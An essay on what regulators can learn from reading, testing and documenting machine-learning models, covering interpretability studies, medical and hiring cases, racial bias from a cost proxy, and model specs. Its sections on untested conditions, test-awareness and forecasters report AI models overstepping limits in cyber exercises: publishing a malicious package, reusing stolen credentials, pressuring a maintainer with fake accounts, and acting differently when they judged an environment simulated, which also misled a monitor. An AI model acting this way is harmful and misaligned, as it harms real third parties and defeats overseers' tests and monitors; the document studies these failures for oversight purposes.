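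Researchers trained 270 networks to accept or reject strings of brackets. A network could classify every training example correctly by checking either that a string had as many opening as closing brackets or that its brackets were properly nested. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()". They disagree only on strings such as ")(", where the counts are equal but the brackets are not properly nested, and the training examples included no such strings.

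All the networks learned to classify at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, but they differed in how they classified unfamiliar ones. Some counted brackets, others checked the nesting, and a few relied only on the first symbol, a shortcut they did not use on familiar strings. An inspector could not have determined which kind of network she had from a perfect test record on familiar strings.

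Li and colleagues examined the networks' attention heads, components that determine how much weight a network gives to each position in the input. In some networks, a head separated the positions where the nesting had broken down from the rest. Networks that did this on familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones. A similar pattern predicted how 79 small language models would turn unfamiliar English sentences into questions.

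The clue did not explain the mechanism. When Li and colleagues disabled the attention patterns, networks with one type of head became worse at applying the nesting rule, as expected. But networks with the more common type became better at it, so those heads had been interfering with the rule they predicted. Li and colleagues compare their approach to genetics, where researchers can link red hair with tolerance to painkillers without supposing that one causes the other.

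This result counts against premise 5 because Li and colleagues looked inside the networks and made good predictions without working out how the networks reached their answers. A regulator would find this hard to repeat. They knew the possible rules in advance and had hundreds of similar networks to compare, while a regulator usually has one model and no list of the rules it might have learned.

### Conditions that nobody tested

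A good test result can become unreliable when conditions change. Suppose a lender's model wrongly refuses every applicant of a certain kind, and one in 10,000 past applicants was of that kind. A random sample of 3,000 files has a 74% chance of including none of them. If the lender then advertises to this group and its share of applicants rises to one in 100, the failure rate will be ten times the upper bound of one in 1,000 supported by a sample with no failures.

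In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four similar incidents, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

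Anthropic's tests before release had found this type of behaviour, but the company admits that they gave no warning of misconduct this severe. Its earlier system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, described one model that justified price-fixing in a business simulation and another that searched a computer for users' login details.

The exercises combined two conditions that Anthropic had never tested together: the environment showed signs of being simulated and signs of being real, and the task had no solution within the permitted scope. When Anthropic reproduced these conditions in a simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs. That figure is probably too high for a fixed environment, because the AI system running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour. But when Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity,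 it found no other incident as bad as the original four. Most of those transcripts would have given a model no opportunity for such an attack. So a behaviour can be extremely rare overall but likely in a particular situation, and a bound on the overall rate doesn't help the people affected by that situation.

### When a model's output depends on whether it looks like a test

The 500 trees can't behave differently in a test, because a test file and a real application contain the same 40 features. A language model's input may include signs of a test, such as messages from supposed colleagues that another language model evidently wrote. If the model's behaviour depends on those signs, test results will not predict how it behaves in use.

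In Anthropic's simulation, every harmful run by Mythos 5 included reasoning that described the situation as at least partly fake. In 76% of these runs, the reasoning described the whole environment as simulated, and in the rest it described the computer systems as real but the people as bots or actors. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions less often, in 31% and 33% of runs, and only after generating a statement that the environment was simulated. These statements were correct, and the models might have behaved better in a real system.

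The models might also have behaved just as badly if they had believed the targets were real. In July, Anthropic said the original incidents happened because the models falsely believed they were attacking simulated targets. It withdrew that explanation in September, partly because of an experiment with the Mythos 5 transcript. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but acted in much the same way. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A model's statements about being in a test are therefore weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

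The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident with Mythos 5, this time after testers deliberately connected the model to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst run, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

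In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right for a regulator, since the opposite policy would excuse any model that mentioned a simulation before misbehaving.

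Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models did better because their training had improved or because they were aware of being tested. If they did better because they were aware, they may be no safer in use. More tests of the same kind can't settle this, because 3 million simulations without a failure show only that a model rarely fails in simulations.

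### Whether an unreadable forecaster helps a regulator

A regulator who adopts a forecaster like the one Levy and colleagues built has two models she can't interpret instead of one. But she doesn't need to understand how the forecaster works to use it, because she can measure how often it is wrong. To do this, she runs the original model on a random sample of cases and compares the results with the forecasts.

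Such a forecaster would be most useful for deciding which cases to check. Suppose a lender uses a language model to assess 100,000 applications, and an official can rerun only 500 of them. The forecaster could pick out the 500 whose results are most likely to change, and the reruns would show whether it was right. Its mistakes would waste some effort but would not mislead her about the cases she checked. Letting the forecaster clear the other 99,500 would be much riskier, especially if the kind of application had changed, because its rankings might then be almost worthless.

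A separate forecaster would be pointless for the 500 trees, because running them takes almost no time or money and gives their exact output. Forecasters are worth having when running a model is slow or expensive, or could do damage, but in those cases it is also hardest to collect enough runs to train and check a forecaster.

An official would also need to know who built the forecaster. Levy and colleagues started their forecaster from a copy of the model they wanted to predict and ran that model many times, so anyone outside the firm would need its weights to do the same. If the official can't get them, she has to rely on a forecaster from the firm she is supervising.

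A well-chosen piece of the model's own text can also mislead some forecasters. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, a language model that reads transcripts for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because the written reasoning described the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Levy and colleagues' forecasters learn from what a model did afterwards, which may make them harder to mislead, but nobody has tried them on a case like this.

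Even an accurate forecaster can't show a refused applicant whether the refusal was fair. It predicts only what its developers trained it to predict, so it would reveal a penalty for parental leave only if someone had already suspected one.

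## How reading a model raises normative questions, and where intuition fails

An official who has measured how often a lender's model is right still has to decide whether the lender should be using it. Premise 2 of Selbst's argument is that someone who understands how a model makes decisions knows what to ask about why it makes them that way. People have read several models and tried to judge them, with mixed success.

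### Five kinds of normative question

A normative question is about whether a goal, a trade-off or a basis for decisions is acceptable. It is easy to confuse with an accuracy question, which is about whether a model's predictions come true, because both can be about the same part of a model.

| Subject | Normative question | Accuracy question |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Should a lender seek out the customers who will pay the most in late fees? | Does the model predict how much each customer will pay in fees? |
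| Target variable | Should someone who missed three payments while in hospital count as a bad borrower? | Does the model predict who will miss three payments? |
| Grounds | May a lender hold a drop in pay after parental leave against an applicant? | Do people with such a drop default more often? |
| Errors | How many reliable applicants may a lender refuse to avoid one default, and may most of them come from one group? | How many reliable applicants does it refuse, and from which groups? |
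| Use | May an employer screen job applicants with a credit score? | Does the score predict how well people do the job? |

Data can answer the accuracy questions. They can inform the normative ones, since a ground for a decision is hard to defend if it predicts nothing, but they can't settle them. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) notes that people who build a system ask whether it is working as intended, while a person subject to its decisions may ask whether it is treating her fairly. If the lender wanted to collect late fees, its model could be working as intended and still be treating a borrower unfairly.

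Pauline Kim claims that without a readable model, people cannot begin to discuss whether its use is justified. She was writing about the behaviour and attributes that drive a model's results, which are its grounds, and about these she is mostly right, since an official can't object to a combination of features that she doesn't know about. Taken literally, though, the claim is too strong. The official can ask about the goal, the target variable and the use of the 500 trees without reading any of them, and can count the errors from the lender's decisions.

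### From a description to a verdict

Selbst and Barocas ask what this conversation would consist of. A statement such as "asthma lowers the score" only describes a rule, so readers have to judge the rule themselves. They argue that readers do this by intuition, the "unacknowledged bridge" between describing a model and evaluating it. This intuition is important because, according to Zerilli in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, most research on explaining models is meant to help people assess whether a decision is justified.

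Intuition connects reading a model to normative questions when the reader recognises a feature, already knows something about it, and can tell a story about how it affected the result. Social scientists use a similar check, called face validity, when they distrust a measure that gives weight to something apparently irrelevant.

### Asthma and snow

In the mid-1990s, researchers tested several kinds of model for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the others treated as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one method produced readable rules, including one under which a history of asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. They also knew that the pattern arose because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients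 straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

The asthma rule accurately described the records, and a test on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed it, although Selbst and Barocas call it obviously wrong. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains that asthmatic patients have a lower risk only if doctors treat them quickly and aggressively. The danger came from the planned use, because a hospital that sent these patients home for their low scores would have withheld the treatment that made the scores low. A hospital that only wanted to forecast deaths under its existing practice could have kept the rule.

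The most accurate models in the study were neural networks, which had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers knew how to correct for asthma, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned to recommend sending them home. This supports Kim, because people couldn't discuss a pattern they were unable to see.

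Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features. The asthma pattern reappeared, and they could have removed it by deleting one term. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which also lowered the predicted risk, were harder to judge. The researchers suspected that these patients too received earlier and better care, but wanted further investigation before removing the terms.

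The curve for age was stranger, with small jumps in risk at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first could reflect retirement and its effects on health insurance. The second might mean that doctors treat patients over 85 differently, in ways that harm them, or it might be an artefact of the model. Reading the curve raises the possibility that very old patients get worse care, which would be a serious matter, but the curve can't show whether they do.

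Selbst and Barocas imagine an even harder case, in which the records link skin cancer, not asthma, with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors would have no explanation for this pattern and no good reason either to delete it or to trust it.

In another well-known case, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed model that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, to find out whether people would notice. Selbst and Barocas present the flaw as a discovery rather than part of the experiment's design. Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of the model's predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After seeing explanations of the same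 predictions, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The change was large, though there was no comparison group and a second look at the two mistakes may have helped some students.

The students could easily reject the model because snow is not part of a wolf. The error came from the researchers' choice of photographs, not from wolves tending to live in snowy places, as people usually say. Selbst and Barocas admit that while writing their article they disagreed about which animal was in the snow until they checked. They conclude that people could have explained the opposite error just as convincingly. Someone relying on intuition can therefore recognize a bad rule but misjudge where it came from, which matters to a developer who wants to repair the data.

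Intuition can also be a better guide than a test score. Ribeiro and colleagues compared the newsgroup model that relied on message headers with a version trained without many of the misleading words. The original did better on newsgroup messages (94% against 88.6%) but worse on websites about religion (57.3% against 69%). People recruited online, who were not experts in machine learning, could generally tell from explanations which model would do better in the real world.

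All these successes concern whether a model would work outside the data it came from. Nobody thinks it unfair for a doctor to consider asthma, and the snow in the wolf example raises no question of fairness either. Selbst and Barocas use two examples from employment law to examine how intuition handles disputes about which grounds for a decision are acceptable.

### Favourite songs and web browsers

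*Incomprehensible Discrimination* (Grimmelmann and Westreich, 2016) is written as a judgment of the supreme court of an imaginary state populated by talking animals. The state's police department hires officers using a model trained on thousands of facts about past employees. Liking a particular pop song, for example, can add 1.8 points to an applicant's score on a scale of 0 to 250. The model does not use an applicant's species, but since the department adopted it, nearly all the recruits have been carnivores. The court accepts the department's measure of job performance, and nobody has shown a fault in the data or the threshold, so only the grounds for the model's scores remain in dispute.

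Four officers represent the department's records:

| Officer | Diet | Job performance | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Herbivore | 50 | 100 |
| Bert | Carnivore | 100 | 150 |
| Charles | Herbivore | 150 | 100 |
| Denise | Carnivore | 200 | 150 |

The model predicts performance, since officers with higher scores perform better on average. But each score is just the average for the officer's group, so Charles scores lower than Bert even though Charles is better at the job. The court rules that when a model disadvantages a protected group, a correlation with performance is not enough to justify it, and the employer must also explain why the model works. The department could do so with evidence that fast music motivates officers to exercise, which helps them catch suspects.

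Selbst and Barocas object that the lack of an explanation doesn't prove that the songs are a stand-in for species, because an unidentified trait might influence both musical taste and performance. That is right in general, but for these four officers the score doesn't separate Amy from Charles or Bert from Denise, so it contains no more information than the officer's diet does. Grimmelmann and Westreich make this calculation themselves. If the score had separated Amy from Charles, the model would have been measuring something besides diet, even if nobody could say what. Intuition about pop songs could not have shown whether it was.

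Selbst and Barocas also understate what the imaginary court demands. They treat it as asking for a story, but its example of a good explanation includes "empirically validated evidence". With that evidence, people could still ask whether an employer should select officers by their taste in music. Grimmelmann and Westreich suggest that an employer who discovers that musical taste is a sign of motivation could assess motivation directly.

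The other example, a real one, comes from a study cited by Kim, which found that employees who had installed a web browser themselves, instead of using the one that came with the computer, stayed longer in their jobs. Kim thought that some hidden trait might explain this, or that it might be a coincidence. Selbst and Barocas quote the chief analytics officer of the company involved, who said that installing a browser marks someone out as "an informed consumer" who makes active choices. This explanation sounds plausible, but it is poor evidence for the finding because he could also have explained the opposite result, by saying that people who reject the standard browser are quick to reject an employer.

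Intuition is better at judging whether the same rule is fair. Someone who applies for a job from a public library may be unable to choose the browser, and many people would think it unfair to mark her down for that. They can reach this view without knowing why browsers predict anything, but they do need to know that the browser counts, which again supports Kim. Selbst and Barocas discuss judgements of validity and fairness together because both rely on intuition, but here intuition works only for fairness.

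### What to do with a strange pattern

If intuition can't settle whether a pattern is acceptable, someone still has to decide whether it stays in the model. Selbst and Barocas find opposite default rules in their examples. The computer scientists expect bad patterns to stand out, so they remove those and keep the rest, while the legal scholars expect good patterns to stand out, so they discard the rest unless the employer can defend it. Kim, Grimmelmann and Westreich would apply this stricter rule only to models that disadvantage a protected group.

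Keeping strange patterns will sometimes leave in a harmful one, like the asthma rule, or a disguised form of discrimination. Discarding them makes the model less accurate, which harms some of the people it judges. For example, an applicant with a short credit history might be a reliable borrower whom the model could identify only by using the strange features.

Suppose a strange pattern has a probability q of being sound. Discarding a sound pattern costs B, and keeping an unsound one costs H. Keeping the pattern then has the lower expected cost if

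(1 − q) × H < q × B, or q > H ÷ (B + H)

If keeping an unsound pattern is as bad as discarding a sound one, it makes sense to keep any pattern that is more likely sound than not. If it is nine times as bad, a pattern should stay only if it is more than 90% likely to be sound. Nobody can estimate that probability well for a pattern they can't explain, so the formula can't settle particular cases. It does show why film recommendations and hospital admissions need different defaults. The pneumonia researchers of the 1990s seem to have understood this. They gave up their most accurate models because the models might contain unsound patterns they hadn't found, which is a stricter approach than Selbst and Barocas's classification of the computer scientists suggests.

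The default also determines who has to investigate. If strange patterns are allowed by default, a rejected applicant has to find the fault in a model she can't see. If the default is to remove them, the firm has to defend them, and it has the data to do so. Grimmelmann and Westreich put the burden on the employer for this reason, and it is a good argument for the stricter rule wherever a model can do serious harm. But a firm with an incentive to justify a pattern will usually find a story, as the browser example suggests, so the rule has to require evidence. The stricter rule also can't be applied pattern by pattern to the 500 trees, because nobody can list their patterns. In practice it would prohibit the trees or force the lender to restrict their features.

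Both defaults apply only to patterns that people find strange, so neither catches a pattern that is familiar and wrong. In the imaginary state, police commanders had long refused to promote herbivores because they thought them too meek to lead. A model that marked down meek applicants would have seemed sensible to those commanders. Selbst and Barocas warn that intuition leads people to accept false findings that match what they already believe.

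### Why causal models can be just as strange

Critics of machine learning often complain that it relies on mere correlation, and some would restrict models to features that cause the outcome. Selbst and Barocas reply that causes can be as hard to make sense of as correlations. A person's behavior on a given day may depend on mood, sleep, food, deliberate choice and much else. An accurate causal model of whether someone repays a loan might include dozens of such influences, and careful experiments can reveal causes nobody expected.

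Selbst and Barocas go too far when they say that a causal model's only advantage in such cases would be more reliable predictions. A causal model also predicts the effects of an intervention. The pneumonia researchers needed such predictions because they wanted to know what would happen to asthmatic patients whom doctors sent home, but the records covered mostly patients who had received intensive care. A causal model could have corrected the asthma rule even if no doctor had found it odd.

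It still wouldn't show which causes should count. Parents who return to work on reduced pay may miss payments because they have less money, but many people would still object to a penalty for parental leave.

Reading a model doesn't show which of its patterns are causal, either. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature and retraining their model would change some of the other curves, because the features are correlated. So a reader puzzled by the jump at age 86 can't be sure it has anything to do with age.

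### How far premise 2 holds

The difficulty for premise 2 is that someone can know a rule without knowing what to ask about it. If she finds the penalty for parental leave, she knows at once what to ask, because she knows what parental leave is, who takes it and why a lender might be tempted to penalise it. But if she finds that a model deducts points for paying bills on a Tuesday, she can ask why without having any idea which of many possible reasons to check. She may still notice that some people can't choose when they pay, but the rule gives her little other guidance.

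Selbst and Barocas think this gap is serious because the value of machine learning lies largely in finding patterns that people would never have thought of. How much of its value comes from such patterns probably varies a great deal. Caruana and colleagues measured accuracy by how reliably a model gave a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. Their readable model, which used features that any doctor would recognise, scored 0.857 on this measure, while a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) scored 0.846. When they replaced the readable model's detailed curves with age bands and other ranges chosen by medical experts, its score fell by only about 0.01. A hospital could give up the unfamiliar detail with little loss of accuracy, and its doctors could question most of what remained.

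A firm that hires by browser or musical taste is in a different position, because it may be paying mainly for the unfamiliar patterns. An official who reads its model will learn which facts about applicants count, and can ask who is unable to meet those criteria. She needs other evidence, such as the outcomes for different groups or the developers' records of their choices, to find out whether the patterns are sound or what the firm could have used instead.

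## Finding the normative questions from outcomes, records and stated goals

The second half of premise 5 is that reading the mechanism is the only way to find out what to ask about a model's goals and design. A case from American health care counts strongly against this. Without using a model's internal rules, researchers discovered that its target variable was unfair.

### A model that predicted cost instead of illness

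Many US hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the hospitals and insurers use models to choose the patients. By industry estimates, they apply such models to about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used of these models in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*.

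They obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. The researchers compared the scores with the patients' diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims.

If the scores measured need, Black and White patients with the same score would be about equally ill. At the 97th percentile, however, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than White patients with the same scores. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally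 ill. The proportion of Black patients among those put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The model did not use race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical costs in the coming year, and it did so about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients' costs were $5,147 and White patients' were $4,995. But Black patients' costs were $1,801 a year lower than those of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this gap, including poverty, difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes. A model that predicted costs accurately was therefore bound to underestimate how ill Black patients were.

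An outcome test judges a model by its outputs over many cases, without examining its mechanism. This model passed one such test and failed another. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten widely used models, including this one, by how well they predicted costs, which could not have revealed the problem. Choosing which outcome matters is a normative decision. Obermeyer and colleagues chose health because the model was supposed to find patients with complex health needs. If the hospital had only wanted to save money, cost would have been the right measure, and critics would have had to challenge the goal.

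The researchers next trained three models of their own on the same patients. The models did not use race and differed only in their target variable. The table describes the patients each model placed in its top 3%.

| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
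| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubles the share of Black patients in the selected group, while the group's share of all spending falls by 4.4 percentage points. The hospital's managers still have to decide which target to use, but these figures replace a vague worry about bias with a question they can answer. The figures also suggest that a real model couldn't reach the simulation's 46.5%, since the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a real model would have to predict.

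The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Doctors had corrected much less of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores.

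### What the researchers could see

Obermeyer and colleagues had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished their study. They worked with the hospital and had the model's inputs, its scores and records of what later happened to the patients. They also knew the target variable. They write that outsiders who lack a model's training data, objective and method can only guess why it treats groups differently.

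Finding the gap required scores, health records and the patients' race. Explaining it also required knowing that the model predicted costs, a one-line fact from the why layer. Reading the model's rules might not have helped. The rules probably gave weight to past spending, and most readers would have found that sensible, because people who need a lot of treatment are often very ill.

A lender would be harder to test this way because it has no repayment records for the applicants it refused, whereas the hospital had health records even for patients with low scores.

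An outcome test also covers only the groups that someone decides to compare. Race was an obvious choice in the United States, but parental leave would not be. An official could have a computer compare every group in the lender's files, but she would get many false alarms. Forty yes-or-no facts about applicants form 780 pairs. If each pair defines a group and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, she should expect about 39. She could discard most of these by repeating the comparisons on new files, and would then have to find out what the remaining groups had in common.

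### What developers could write down

Selbst and Barocas propose that developers explain a model by documenting how they made it. The record would cover the values and constraints that shaped their definition of the problem, how these affected the model, and how people use its outputs to make decisions. Much of this can't be found in the finished model, including the options the developers rejected. When people can't judge by intuition whether a strange rule is acceptable, Selbst and Barocas think developers can sometimes justify it by documenting "due care and thoughtfulness".

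In their credit example, a lender might want to minimise defaults, maximise profit, or reach good borrowers whom other lenders overlook. Suppose it has enough money for one more loan and three people apply:

| Applicant | Chance of default | Expected profit | Credit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2% | £150 | Long |
| Ben | 9% | £400, mostly from late fees | Long |
| Cara | 8%, but very uncertain | £120 | Almost none |

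The first goal favours Ada, the second Ben and the third Cara. One sentence in a design record would reveal which goal the lender had chosen, but neither the 500 trees nor the three-line scorecard would. An official who read that sentence could then ask whether the lender should seek out people who pay late, or whether it should turn Cara away because nobody has lent to her before.

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein think such records could help to prove discrimination. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), they distinguish the finished model, which scores people, from the training process, in which developers choose the objective, the features and the examples. A loan officer who discriminates may hide her reasons or not know them, but investigators who have the data for a model can change one of the developers' choices, train it again and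 see who gains and who loses. Mullainathan also worked on the health-care study, whose three models are an experiment of this kind. Investigators could do the same with the 500 trees, for example by no longer counting payments missed during a stay in hospital, and compare the results without understanding how either version works.

In *"Explaining" Machine Learning Reveals Policy Challenges* (2020), the economist Diane Coyle and the computer scientist Adrian Weller argue that politicians often keep a policy's aims vague so that people with different priorities can support it. A model needs an explicit objective, so somebody has to decide how much of one aim to give up for another. Nearly everyone could agree that the health-care programme should help patients and save money, but a target that combines health with cost needs weights that set how many dollars of avoidable spending count as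 much as one chronic condition. Hospitals faced this trade-off before they had models, but they could leave it unstated. The danger now is that a programmer writes the weights into the code without the officials responsible for the programme knowing about the trade-off.

### What a record can't replace

In *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019), the law professor Katherine Strandburg compares designing a model to the work of government agencies that turn a legislature's goals into detailed rules. She points out that in large organisations, some people set the goals for decisions, others write the criteria, and others apply the criteria to cases. They all depend on explanations from one another, and an inscrutable model can interrupt every one of these exchanges.

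She concludes that developers can still serve many of the purposes of explaining a rule, because they can explain much about a model's design, function and use. A lender can defend its goal, target variable, choice of past loans and tests even if it can't explain its model's 500 trees.

Strandburg identifies two problems that such information doesn't solve. People find it harder to judge whether the criteria will work in unusual cases or new situations, and data scientists find it harder to work with experts in the subject. The pneumonia models of the 1990s illustrate both. If doctors had seen only a design record for the neural network, they would have learned that it predicted deaths from hospital records. They might have asked whether some patients had received better treatment than others, but the design record would not have pointed them to the dangerous pattern for asthma.

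### Self-serving and incomplete records

Design records can mislead because the firm under review writes them. A lender might describe a model designed to select late payers as one that predicts "customer value", and leave out a rejected version that refused loans to fewer women. Even an honest firm can't record what nobody noticed, such as the penalty for parental leave.

But people can find a problem in a record even if those who wrote it saw none. The manufacturer of the health-care model followed industry-wide practice, so an honest record would have listed next year's medical costs as the target variable without any sign of concern. A reader who knew about unequal access to American health care could have asked whether equally ill people have the same medical costs, even with no training in machine learning. It therefore matters more that a record states what the model predicts than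 that it discusses fairness.

An official can also check parts of the record. If she trains a model on the documented data with the documented target variable and its scores differ widely from the lender's, she has good reason to doubt the documentation. She can't recover the alternative models the lender tried and deleted, but she can train some of her own, which may be more useful. She can't check the lender's stated motives in a similar way. A record the developers kept while they worked is better evidence of their motives than one they wrote after a complaint, which is an argument for requiring firms to keep records from the start.

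### Why a language model's training objective says so little

A credit model's target variable is close to a statement of its goal. A language model's training objective is much less informative, because developers would use next-token prediction both for a model that gives medical advice and for one that writes propaganda. The later training on ratings is no clearer, because an official still has to ask what the raters were looking for.

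Some developers now publish their answer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour, covering conflicting instructions, risky situations, honesty and style, among other things. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes between giving a model clear rules to follow and cultivating good judgement and values. Anthropic mostly prefers judgement, arguing that a model needs to understand the reasons for its instructions to apply them in new situations. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions for especially high stakes, and concedes that rules can make a model more predictable, transparent and testable. An official checking a model against its constitution will therefore find the prohibitions much easier to test than the rest.

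These documents contain normative choices that anyone can question without seeing the model's weights. Suppose a company builds a service on an OpenAI model and instructs the model to reply only with a single haiku. A user asks for three. Under the Model Spec, the model must write only one, because the company's instruction has higher authority than the user's. That is harmless for poetry, but an official might ask whether a bank's instructions should also override those of a customer who wants to compare loans.

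A published document is much less useful for finding bad intentions. Alan Chan of the research organisation GovAI warns that developers are unlikely to publish objectionable aims, such as a secret loyalty. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan also warns that if the public starts to judge developers by how well their models follow the documents, developers might make their commitments vaguer or drop the ones that are hard to keep.

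### Using disagreement to find the questions

Reading a specification reveals the trade-offs its writers considered. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for trade-offs the writers had missed. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They then had language models write requests for which no answer could fully satisfy both values in a pair. In one request, a user about to address the board wants a paragraph promising that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve the company's IT costs, with no caveats.

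Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. A language model rated each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the twelve ratings and treated 1.5 or more as high. Six ratings of 6 and six of 3 would just reach that threshold. More than 70,000 of about 300,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

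Zhang and colleagues then checked answers from five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. On the requests where the models disagreed most, all five failed the check 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. If five very different answers all break the rules, there may be no way to obey them, and the researchers found principles that contradict one another. The three language models that judged the answers agreed only about 70% of the time, partly because they interpreted the principles differently.

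The link between disagreement and faulty rules is uncertain, because a difficult request could cause both disagreement and mistakes even under a perfect specification. But the method only has to pick out cases that people should read, and it seems to do that well. It is also the clearest example of a search that finds unanticipated normative questions without examining a model's internals.

An official could try something similar on the 500 trees by training a simple scorecard on the same past loans and reading the files of the applicants on whom the two models disagree most. If the trees penalise parental leave and the scorecard doesn't, some of those applicants should have a year of low income followed by a return to work on reduced pay. She might recognise the pattern after reading a few dozen files. This would fail if the scorecard penalised the same people, but simple scorecards tend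 to miss rules that depend on several features at once.

### Whether models follow the documents

A specification states what a developer wants, but the model may have learned something else. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 2,360 prompts based on documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For the main result, the researchers used each developer's own model to judge whether its answers complied with that developer's rules. Anthropic's models complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. These figures don't estimate how often the models break the rules in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts to produce a range of good and bad answers. The figures also describe models that are now old.

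OpenAI's rule about imminent harm tells a model to offer a disclaimer and generic advice in a dangerous situation, without detailing what the advice is for. Several models explained how to perform CPR, and the judges marked them as non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording of the rule, since CPR would help prevent the harm. A low score can therefore mean that the rule is bad and the model is behaving well. Whether a chatbot should teach first aid in an emergency is a normative question, and people found it by comparing a model's answers with a written goal.

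OpenAI now publishes its own tests of whether its models follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports results on 596 prompts covering 225 clauses. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, was also the grader, so it may have favoured answers like its own. Guo and Wolfe compared its grades with people's judgements while preparing the grading instructions, which reduces this worry. They also caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts are not weighted by importance or by how often such requests occur. The test includes no prompts designed to trick the model and none in which the model acts as an agent.

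Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 5 scores particularly high on adherence to the constitution. An official who saw only that result would not have expected the model to act harmfully in 31% of the company's simulated cybersecurity exercises. The two findings may be compatible, however, since the model acted this way only after stating that the environment was simulated.

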